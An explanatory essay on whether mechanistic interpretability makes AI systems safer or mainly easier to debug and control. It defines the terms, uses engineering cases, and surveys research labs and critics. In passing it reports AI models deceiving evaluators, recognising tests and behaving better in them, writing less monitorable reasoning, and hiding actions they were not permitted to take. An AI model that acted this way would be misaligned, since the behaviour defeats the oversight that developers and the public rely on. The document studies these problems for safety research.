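# Does Understanding How AI Models Work Make Them Safer, or Mainly Easier to Control?

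## Reliability, understanding, control and safety as separate properties

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network, the kind of program behind almost all current AI systems, produces its outputs. Researchers read the numbers a network computes, guess what some of them do, and test the guess by changing those numbers and observing the effect on the output. Many of these researchers took up the work because they hoped it would make AI safer, but whether it does is disputed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask this question and observe that many earlier studies assumed the answer was yes without testing it. The rival view is that understanding mainly makes a model's behaviour easier to trace, debug and change. That would be useful, but a developer could gain a great deal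 of this ability without making the public any safer.

Part of the dispute comes from words. Four properties tend to run together when people discuss AI, and they have these meanings here:

- Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions.
- Mechanistic understanding is knowing which internal parts produce a behaviour, and what would happen if someone changed them.
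- Control is the ability to change a model's behaviour in a predicted way without unwanted side effects.
- Safety is how little harm a system causes, in the conditions in which people really use it.

Tractability is how quickly and precisely people can find the cause of a behaviour and change it. On the rival view, understanding mainly improves tractability.

Reliability, understanding, control and safety are easy to confuse because they often improve together. If a company announces that its researchers found and removed the internal cause of a fault, most listeners will assume the model has improved on all four counts, and sometimes they will be right. Definitions in the field can add to the confusion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its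 behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition is sensible for people who want their research to be useful, but it counts some gains in control as gains in understanding, so it is of little help in asking whether understanding leads to control.

NIST, the US standards agency, keeps the properties further apart. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework the agency is now revising, lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It claims that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. In the terms above, that is mostly a claim about tractability.

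### What a neural network is, and why its makers do not know how it works

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text or a picture enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (replacing negative results with zero, for example) and passes the results on. A large language model has billions of weights, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads a shared list of running totals and adds its own output to them. The totals at any depth are therefore the input plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

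Developers choose a network's design, its training data and a measure of error, but they do not set its weights by hand. A training program makes small adjustments to the weights in whatever direction lowers the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting network performs well but comes with no description of how it does so. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

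A developer can print out every weight and activation in a model without knowing what the numbers do, and the explanation can be strange. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A person would add and then subtract twelve. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and the researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

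### Features, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering

To see what it means to read a network's activations, suppose a network had only three activations and three messages produced the following values.

| Message | Activations | Anger score | French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, in English | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Calm, in French | (4, −3, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Angry, in French | (7, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |

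No single activation tracks anger. The first activation, for example, is higher for the calm French message (4) than for the angry English one (3). But 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second gives 5 for both angry messages and 0 for the calm one. Similarly, 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second tracks whether the message is in French.

Anger in this example is a feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something people can name. It lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the score measures how far the activations point that way. Real features often seem to be directions like this, though Barez and colleagues collect quite a few counterexamples and treat the idea as a useful approximation.

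A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a network's activations. Training it on many messages that people had labelled angry or calm would give it weights like 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and it would flag any message that scored above, say, 2.5. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each set of activations as a few active features from a very large list. A good one would turn (7, 1, 1) into "feature 12 at strength 5, feature 80 at strength 5, feature 311 at strength 1", with every other feature at zero. A person or another model would then have to work out that feature 12 represents anger. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models this way.

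Features are the things a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation on them. In one well-studied case, two attention heads (parts that move information from one position in a text to another) together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

Steering changes what a model does by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. Subtracting five times the anger direction from the activations for the angry French message, (7, 1, 1), gives (4, −3, 1), the same activations as for the calm French message.

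That result is unusually clean. Three numbers have room for only three directions at right angles to one another, and many researchers think that real networks represent far more features than they have activations, so that the directions must overlap. Suppose a fourth feature, urgency, lies along (0, 0.6, 0.8). The same subtraction unintentionally lowers the urgency score by 2.4. This is why the definition of control refers to side effects.

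### Reliability without understanding, and the reverse

Many medical treatments show that reliability does not require understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. They relied on evidence of results, from experience and later from randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive a drug or not and compare the outcomes. Whether such evidence is enough for an AI system is a separate question.

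In medicine, too, patients have suffered because their doctors trusted an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to recur. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Something similar happened with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants for end-stage breast cancer, which also rested on a plausible theory of how the treatment worked.

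Understanding in the sense defined above requires knowing what would happen under a change, and the trials showed that those doctors were wrong about that. Similarly, a label such as "anger" on a network's feature is a theory until somebody alters the feature and gets the predicted effect. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible.

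A system that people understand completely can still give wrong answers. Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Microsoft's support page *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains why. An older program, Lotus 1-2-3, made the assumption because it simplified the handling of leap years, and Excel copied it so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Microsoft could correct the error but has decided not to, because a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Leaving the error affects only one function, which returns the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900, and few people use such dates.

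Microsoft understands this behavior and could change it at any time, yet the function remains unreliable for those dates. The fault is also nearly harmless. The function gets the calendar wrong but is perfectly compatible with Lotus 1-2-3, so whether it counts as unreliable at all depends on what Excel is meant to do. A reliability figure means little unless the system's purpose is specified.

### Why reliable systems cause harm

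That dependence on purpose distinguishes reliability from safety. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the standard treatment in engineering, begins its critique of traditional safety engineering by challenging the assumption that a system whose parts do not fail will have no accidents. In engineering, a failure means that a component does not perform its intended function, and reliability is the probability that it meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Neither definition involves loss, whereas safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

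Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Deploying the spacecraft's legs during descent produced spurious signals, as expected. The engineers of the onboard software had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

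Reliability and safety also differ at the level of a whole system. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A language model that carries out every instruction accurately is also reliable, but it is dangerous when the instruction comes from someone planning a crime. Unreliability can also make a system safer. Leveson describes plant operators who prevent accidents by ignoring their prescribed procedures, which makes them unreliable as operators.

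Increasing reliability can sometimes reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but a rupture may do more damage because it happens at a higher pressure. Similarly, when people trust an AI agent with larger tasks because it rarely fails, its failures may do more damage, although how often this happens is an empirical question.

### Understanding and a repair, but no safety yet

People can understand and control a system and still fail to prevent harm. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a loss of precision in the system's timekeeping. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer's 24-bit registers could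 not hold the converted time exactly. The error grew for as long as the system ran. After 8 hours it was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the radar's search area by 55 metres. After 100 hours, about as long as the Dhahran battery had been running, it was 0.3433 seconds, which shifted the search area by 687 metres.

The Army knew about the problem beforehand. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the radar's search window had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

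Between 16 and 26 February, the people responsible for the Patriot understood the fault and had a fix for it, but the soldiers at Dhahran were no safer than before. One reason was that wartime transport delayed the fix. Another was that officials knew the mechanism but did not use the data to calculate how long the system could run before it could no longer track a Scud. That happened once the shift reached 50 per cent, and because the shift grew in proportion to time, a simple extrapolation gives about 20 hours. If the warning had included that figure, the crews could have restarted the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

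### Safety without understanding

Protecting people from a failure does not always require being able to explain it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry even if nobody has foreseen every way it might sink.

But a footnote in *Engineering a Safer World* describes a case where safety did depend on understanding. In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines exploded often and disastrously. Engineers had learned a great deal about thermodynamics and how steam acted in the cylinder, but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. The safety devices they added did not work because the designers did not know what went on inside a boiler.

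The difference between the two stories may lie in where the protection acts. A lifeboat limits the loss whatever caused it, but a device meant to stop a boiler from exploding has to act on the cause, so its designer needs to know the cause. The boiler engineers understood a lot about their engines, but not the part they needed to understand to prevent explosions. AI systems have both kinds of protection. A rule that a person must approve every payment resembles the lifeboat, whereas an attempt to remove a tendency to deceive from a model's weights is much more like the boiler device. If this is right, how much understanding matters for safety will depend on the hazard and on what other protection is available.

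### Understanding without control, and control without understanding

For neural networks, the most important distinction is between knowing a mechanism and being able to change what it does. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, and confirming by intervention that it contributes to a behaviour, does not guarantee reliable control of that behaviour. The mechanism may be one of several that produce it. When someone disables one component, others can also take over part of its work, which is known as the hydra effect. A change that works on one task or model may not work on another.

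People can also control a model's behaviour before they understand it. Researchers found a single direction in the activations of language models that they could use to make the models more or less likely to refuse a request. They could do this without knowing how a model decides what to refuse, and according to the survey, the direction may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

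Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer patients' questions. Its developer trains it further, and it gets more answers right on a medical test. The model is now more reliable, but nobody understands better how it works, and patients may be no safer if the remaining mistakes are about doses. A research group then works out how the model recognises the names of drugs. So far this improves only understanding, because studying the network doesn't change its weights, so its answers stay the same. Next, engineers find a direction that makes answers longer or shorter, exactly as predicted and with no other effect. This gives them control over the length of answers, which wasn't harming anyone. Finally, the clinic makes patients safer without changing the model by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist.

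These cases show only that a gain in one property is not by itself evidence of a gain in another. The properties may still be related in practice, and understanding may well improve safety, as it seems to have done with boilers.

### What "control" and "safer" mean here

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses "control" in a broad sense, tied to setting and achieving goals, in which a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control. In that sense, people can lose some control to AI systems far less capable than the superintelligence usually featured in warnings about loss of control. Here, control means only the ability to change a model's behaviour predictably. A company with very precise control of its model in this narrow sense might use that control in ways that leave everyone else with less say over their own affairs.

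Safety is a property of a system in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which processes inputs and generates outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. The clinic's pharmacist is not part of the model, but patients deal with the whole arrangement, so whether they are harmed depends on the pharmacist as well as the model.

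An advance in understanding therefore makes a system safer if the system causes less harm in real use than it would have caused without the advance. This includes harm from deliberate misuse, although harm that a criminal intends is hardly an unplanned loss in Leveson's sense. A correction does not count until it reaches the people at risk. Good test results are evidence of safety to the extent that the test resembles real use, which is a serious limitation because some models now recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

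The comparison must also account for what the system still does. Leveson remarks that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build one. Similarly, a model that refused every request would cause very little harm but would be useless. A claim that understanding made a system safer is therefore most informative when the system still does roughly the same work.

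## The arguments that understanding brings safety, only control, or neither

Researchers who accept that definition of safety still disagree about whether studying a model's internals helps to achieve it. A few years ago many of them took for granted that it does. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, began by calling an understanding of AI systems' inner workings "critical for ensuring value alignment and safety". (Value alignment means that a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue.)

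Opinion has since divided. Some still expect understanding to let developers verify that a model is safe. Others value it mainly as a way to find, debug and change particular behaviours, and two large AI companies have moved their interpretability teams toward this work. Some critics think mechanistic interpretability is the wrong tool.

### Verifying that a model is safe

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued that understanding models would make them safer. He wrote that many of the dangers of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does, so developers cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Deception is the clearest example. A developer can look for it by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares this to finding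 out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Not understanding models also makes it hard to block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), since people discover each one only by trying it. It also keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can say in advance how bad they might be.

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Such a scan would not prove that a model is safe, and it would mostly diagnose problems rather than fix them. Amodei compares it to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see how the treatment is going. A scan could still contribute to safety directly, because a developer could refuse to release a model that failed it. Amodei thinks such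 tests will probably be a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models.

He admitted that the goal was some way off. Even if researchers had identified every concept and circuit in a model, he wrote, one could still ask "So what?" Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the share found would be 3 per cent or less. He would still bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and he announced that Anthropic wanted interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

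Barez and colleagues cite Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, as an advocate of complete causal understanding of a model's computation, even where this takes substantial resources. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argued that such understanding matters most when a model's behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not it is scheming. Gao compared the gain to a programmer's move from print statements to a proper debugger. A debugger helps a programmer find faults faster, but it doesn't fix them or show that no others remain. Researchers with less ambitious goals could therefore accept one of Gao's main reasons for seeking complete understanding.

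### Worth having without guarantees

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the ambitious hope. In 2025 he published a post whose title gives his conclusion, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The tools are imperfect, and when they find nothing, they may have missed something. Nanda argued that tests of outward behaviour are unreliable too, so developers should combine the two methods rather than depend on either alone. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want", but thought the field had already achieved useful things. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summed up his view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

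How useful an unreliable method is depends on what other methods a developer has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behavioural test misses 30 per cent of deceptive models and a test of internals also misses 30 per cent. Using both would miss only 9 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 30 per cent if they miss the same models. Nanda's case for imperfect interpretability therefore depends partly on it failing in different cases from other methods. That seems plausible, because a model may learn to give good answers in tests without changing what a probe would detect in its activations, but researchers have to measure whether it is true.

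### Two laboratories change their priorities

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team now chooses its work. They first pick a problem that matters for preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks). Then they choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would show progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals, and they agree that this approach is broader than classic mechanistic interpretability.

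Part of the reason was disappointing research. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a lower error meant if the error was still well above zero. The team learned far more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that this did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

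The team's leading example of better practice came from Anthropic. Researchers there used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, which exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better in this case than more complex methods.

The team still thinks that very incomplete understanding has already been useful for safety, and that near-complete understanding is far out of reach and may not be necessary. But one of its observations counts against the older hope. Today's models are quite different from the future systems the team worries about, so most of what researchers learn about a particular model has no direct use and is valuable mainly for showing which methods work.

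Critics of the new approach worry about the research it will discourage. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict how understanding mechanics would change the world. The team had already conceded that it might be sacrificing some breakthroughs and that part of the field should do open-ended work. It replied that such work attracts more researchers than its value warrants because they enjoy it.

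*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, makes a more specific complaint. Work on models' internals is expensive, and researchers now judge it against less expensive black-box methods. The projects that continue are those that beat the black-box methods, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. That comparison seems right for someone who only wants to know whether a system has become safer. The complaint would be stronger if the black-box methods were about to get worse.

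On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is concerned that people who monitor a model by reading its outputs and reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes it more urgent to develop methods that read activations.

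Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have actually misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real targets and models trying to hide things they were not permitted to do. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking", or what in its situation led it to act that way.

The two teams have moved in a similar direction for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind's team emphasised how far away full understanding was and how well simple methods worked, whereas Lindsey mostly cited a growing need. Both changes are evidence of what well-informed people expect to be useful soon, but much weaker evidence of what full understanding would do for safety. Anthropic's team no longer makes full understanding its main goal, but this does not contradict Amodei's essay, because a method for catching misbehaviour that a model leaves out of its written reasoning would do part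 of what he wanted a scan to do.

### The case that it is the wrong tool

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott responded to Amodei's optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They called the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent", citing a series of methods that caused excitement but then produced disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers worked intensively for months to find a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

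Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made a similar case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce the risks of advanced AI and rejected most of them, arguing among other things that nobody was close to being able to audit a model for deception. The post is now mainly of historical interest, since much of the relevant evidence is more recent.

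Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is a fair warning about early excitement, but some of its items are weak evidence for their conclusion. One is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision. Barez and colleagues class these with methods that identify which inputs matter but not how the model computes outputs from them, so their failure is little evidence about methods that study those computations. The phrase "roughly nonexistent" is also hard to reconcile with Lindsey's account of a team investigating real incidents in 2026. However, Lindsey is not a neutral source, and a simpler method might have settled the same investigations.

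Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They think developers can control a model by setting a safety objective and directly engineering compliance with it, without knowing the detailed mechanism. They therefore disagree with the pragmatic researchers less than one might expect, since both favour changing behaviour by whatever means work.

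### The tractability argument in four premises

The view that understanding mainly helps people find, debug and change behaviour rests on an argument that neither laboratory has set out in full. It has four premises:

1. To know a mechanism is to know what would change if someone intervened on it.
2. This knowledge shortens the search for the cause of a fault and narrows the repair.
3. It does not lower the present failure rate until someone makes a repair.
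4. It does not tell anyone what the model should value.

If these are all true, the direct product of understanding is tractability, and any gain in safety depends on what people do next.

The first premise comes from the philosophy of causation. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention here is a change to the supposed cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. On this account, someone who can explain an event can also answer questions about how it would have gone if things had been different.

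A probe on a neural network may be like the barometer, because the pattern it reads may predict a behaviour without affecting it. So Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only when researchers then intervene on the directions it finds. Woodward's account therefore fits the field well, and it also explains why understanding and control are so closely related.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose the clinic's model sometimes recommends adult doses for children. The developer can see that the answers are wrong, but not why. The model might never have learned children's doses. It might have learned them but fail to register the patient's age, or it might register the age but fail to retain it through a long conversation. Each cause needs a different repair. If the developer finds where the model represents the patient's age, and changing it from adult to child corrects the dose,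 that suggests the model has learned the right dose but isn't registering the age. The developer can then work on that and leave the model's knowledge of drugs alone.

This premise is only sometimes true. Other components can take over from the one a developer changes, as in the hydra effect. The developer may also reach the same diagnosis with less work by restating the child's age at the end of the prompt. The time that understanding saves has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot from fault to fault.

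The third premise is close to a truism if it concerns only the model, because studying the weights doesn't change them. It needs qualifying if it concerns the whole system. A monitor that reads a model's activations could stop a harmful action, so the system would cause less harm even though the model was as faulty as before. A company might also learn something alarming about a model and decide not to release it. The premise is therefore better stated as the broader claim that understanding does not reduce harm until someone acts on it, whether by repairing the model, adding a monitor or withdrawing the product.

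This amendment narrows the gap between the tractability argument and Amodei's position. His scan would reduce harm by informing decisions about release, without any repair. The remaining dispute is over how far anyone could trust a scan that found nothing.

The fourth premise is that knowing how a model works doesn't settle how it should behave. Suppose researchers learn exactly how a model decides whether to give a patient a blunt prognosis. They could then make it blunter or gentler, but people would still have to choose between the two by thinking about what patients need and who is entitled to decide. A developer with poor judgement or bad intentions could use the same knowledge to make the model worse.

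Understanding does help here by revealing what a model is currently pursuing, and people can correct a bad goal more easily once they know about it. This may prove very important, but somebody must still recognise the goal as bad.

### Whether ease of repair is already part of safety

One objection to the tractability argument is that it separates ease of repair from safety too sharply. If engineers can find and fix a system's faults quickly, people will suffer from those faults for less time, so ease of repair would already be part of safety.

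Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose the clinic's model answers 5,000 questions a day and gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, which is one dangerous answer every two days. The number of dangerous answers from this fault is

daily rate × (days until someone notices + days until a repair is in use).

If the clinic takes 20 days to notice the fault and 30 more to repair it, the model gives about 25 dangerous answers. If knowledge of the mechanism cuts the repair to 3 days, the number falls to about 12. The objection is right that this is a gain in safety.

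By the same formula, even an instant repair would leave the 10 dangerous answers given in the days before anyone noticed the fault. The repair also has to work, the company has to want to make it, and it has to reach users in time. The Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran a day late. If nobody ever notices the fault, being able to repair it quickly doesn't help. Understanding might also shorten the time until someone notices, but then it is helping with detection as well as repair.

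Some harms also leave no time for a repair. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, finding the cause the next day doesn't help those patients. The people most worried about advanced AI tend to worry about failures like this on a far larger scale, so they value ease of repair mainly for faults that first appear in a milder form.

The reply to the objection is that ease of repair contributes to safety under certain conditions, so anyone judging an advance should check whether those conditions hold. They often will when faults are frequent, visible and reversible. This is consistent with the tractability argument, which is only that easier repair doesn't automatically improve safety.

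### Whether a record of reliability is enough

A different objection is that people may not need to understand how AI models work. Doctors came to trust aspirin because of its results, so perhaps developers and users can come to trust AI systems the same way.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a general version of this idea in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, many of which are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argued that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its mathematics and its output against the world, and from testing whether results survive small changes in the assumptions. It can also come from the past successes and failures of similar simulations and from expert knowledge.

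Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) applies a related scepticism to machine learning. Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretable systems for some further purpose, such as detecting discrimination or justifying a decision, and that they can often achieve it in other ways. For instance, one can check whether a model treats two groups of loan applicants differently by comparing its decisions for each group.

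This seems right for many ordinary uses. If the clinic tests its model on 30,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers, standard statistics gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000. This conclusion requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it does assume that the test questions are a random sample of those patients will ask, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

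Language models can violate that requirement in ways that drugs in clinical trials cannot. Some models recognise tests and behave better in them. Barez and colleagues describe several other problems. Test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores. Two models can give identical answers in a test even though one relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. When a model keeps learning from its users after release, the test results describe an earlier version.

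Understanding has the last problem too, because a change to the weights can also change the mechanism. And the weakness of behavioural tests does not show that internal tests work better. A defender of Durán and Formanek could add that a "brain scan" of a model's activations is only as trustworthy as its record of being right. This is a good point, and it means that even someone who wants to verify models by looking inside them needs evidence that the scan is reliable.

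A record of results is therefore enough when the tests resemble real use and other protections, like the clinic's pharmacist, can catch what the tests miss. Developers need another kind of evidence when a model might act differently in the situations that matter most, and the model's internals are one place to look for it.

### Whether a complex system allows a useful account of its parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a more theoretical argument, which casts doubt on the second premise of the tractability argument. They write that a neural network is a complex system, with a vast number of components and countless weak connections among them. Scientists do not usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behavior by adding up the contributions of their neurons.

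They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave things out, because the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a much smaller model. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases in which AI systems are dangerous.

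Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputes the premise that networks are so tangled. In 2023 researchers could make sense of very few neurons. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable on its most generous measure. The usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames ordinary and mostly fixable problems, including weak tools and design flaws in older networks. After a few design changes, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90 per cent of the units examined have one main function and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

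If these results hold up, they would remove one reason for pessimism. Cammarata presents them as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one job". Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe these results. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how billions of connections among them produce a decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept all of Cammarata's figures and still say that the important properties appear only at a higher level.

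A better reply is that the tractability argument does not require complete understanding. Someone repairing one fault in a model needs to understand only that fault, just as mechanics repair cars without modelling the turbulence in the cylinders. Nanda and colleagues attribute the field's practical successes to this kind of partial understanding.

Woodward's account of causation also allows high-level explanations. Heating the gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure, and this is a good causal explanation even though it does not mention molecules. Similarly, a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism if changing the pattern changes the behaviour. Researchers in representation engineering look for such patterns, so when they succeed, they may supply a little of the understanding that Hendrycks and Hiscott say developers can do without.

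The argument from complexity is a much stronger objection to verifying that a model is safe than to repairing a known fault. A developer can repair a known fault while ignoring most of the model, but showing that the model has no dangerous tendencies would also require accounting for unusual cases, which a short explanation is likely to omit.

### An assumption that is "largely untested"

Barez and colleagues reviewed methods up to the middle of 2026 and concluded that the step from mechanistic understanding to safer systems is "largely untested". They direct this at researchers who assume that the step is automatic, but it does not support the claim that interpretability has failed either. The tractability argument also needs testing, because it assumes that understanding shortens the search for faults and narrows repairs. Evidence for that would have to include cases where people tried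 to do the same work without such understanding.

The survey examines what each method allows people to do in practice, such as detecting deceptive behaviour or identifying dangerous capabilities, and whether they could do it just as well without interpretability. It describes evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

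## How to test whether an advance in understanding made a system safer

Nobody can watch the same system both with an advance in understanding and without it, so anyone who claims that the advance reduced harm has to construct a comparison. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the outcome that should improve.
2. Choose the strongest method that ignores the model's internals, and give it the same effort.
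3. Test both methods on inputs unlike those that the researchers used to build the new tool.
4. Check that the finding is causal.
5. State how much of the model the researchers examined.

### Naming the outcome

Some claims are too vague to test. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give the example of work whose stated use is that it "could inform safety research". No experiment could contradict that. They don't object to exploratory research, but a claim about safety needs something a tester can count.

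The right measure depends on how the understanding is used. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish three ways interpretability could help someone assess a model: fixing problems, detecting faulty mechanisms, and predicting problems before they arise. For a repair, a tester can measure how long people take to find the cause and which of the model's other abilities the repair damages. For detection, the natural measure is how many faults the detector misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. For a prediction, researchers can write down which inputs they expect to make the model fail and then try them.

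Both methods have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every answer would miss nothing. The clinic's model answers 5,000 questions a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent the pharmacist would receive about 50 harmless answers a day. At 10 per cent the pharmacist would receive about 500 and would probably stop reading them carefully.

These measures are proxies for harm in use. A tester who can count harm directly should do so, but serious harm is often rare or has not happened yet. When harm can't be counted, the tester has to explain how a better score would lead to less of it. The tester should also record how much useful work the system still does.

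### A strong baseline, given equal effort

Researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve". They want new methods compared with ordinary ones such as prompting (changing the model's instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further).

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, makes a similar case in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. Marks wants researchers to show that interpretability methods beat other methods in a "fair fight" over a goal that does not mention interpretability. Making a model more honest is such a goal, but finding the circuit for honesty is not, because only an interpretability method could do that.

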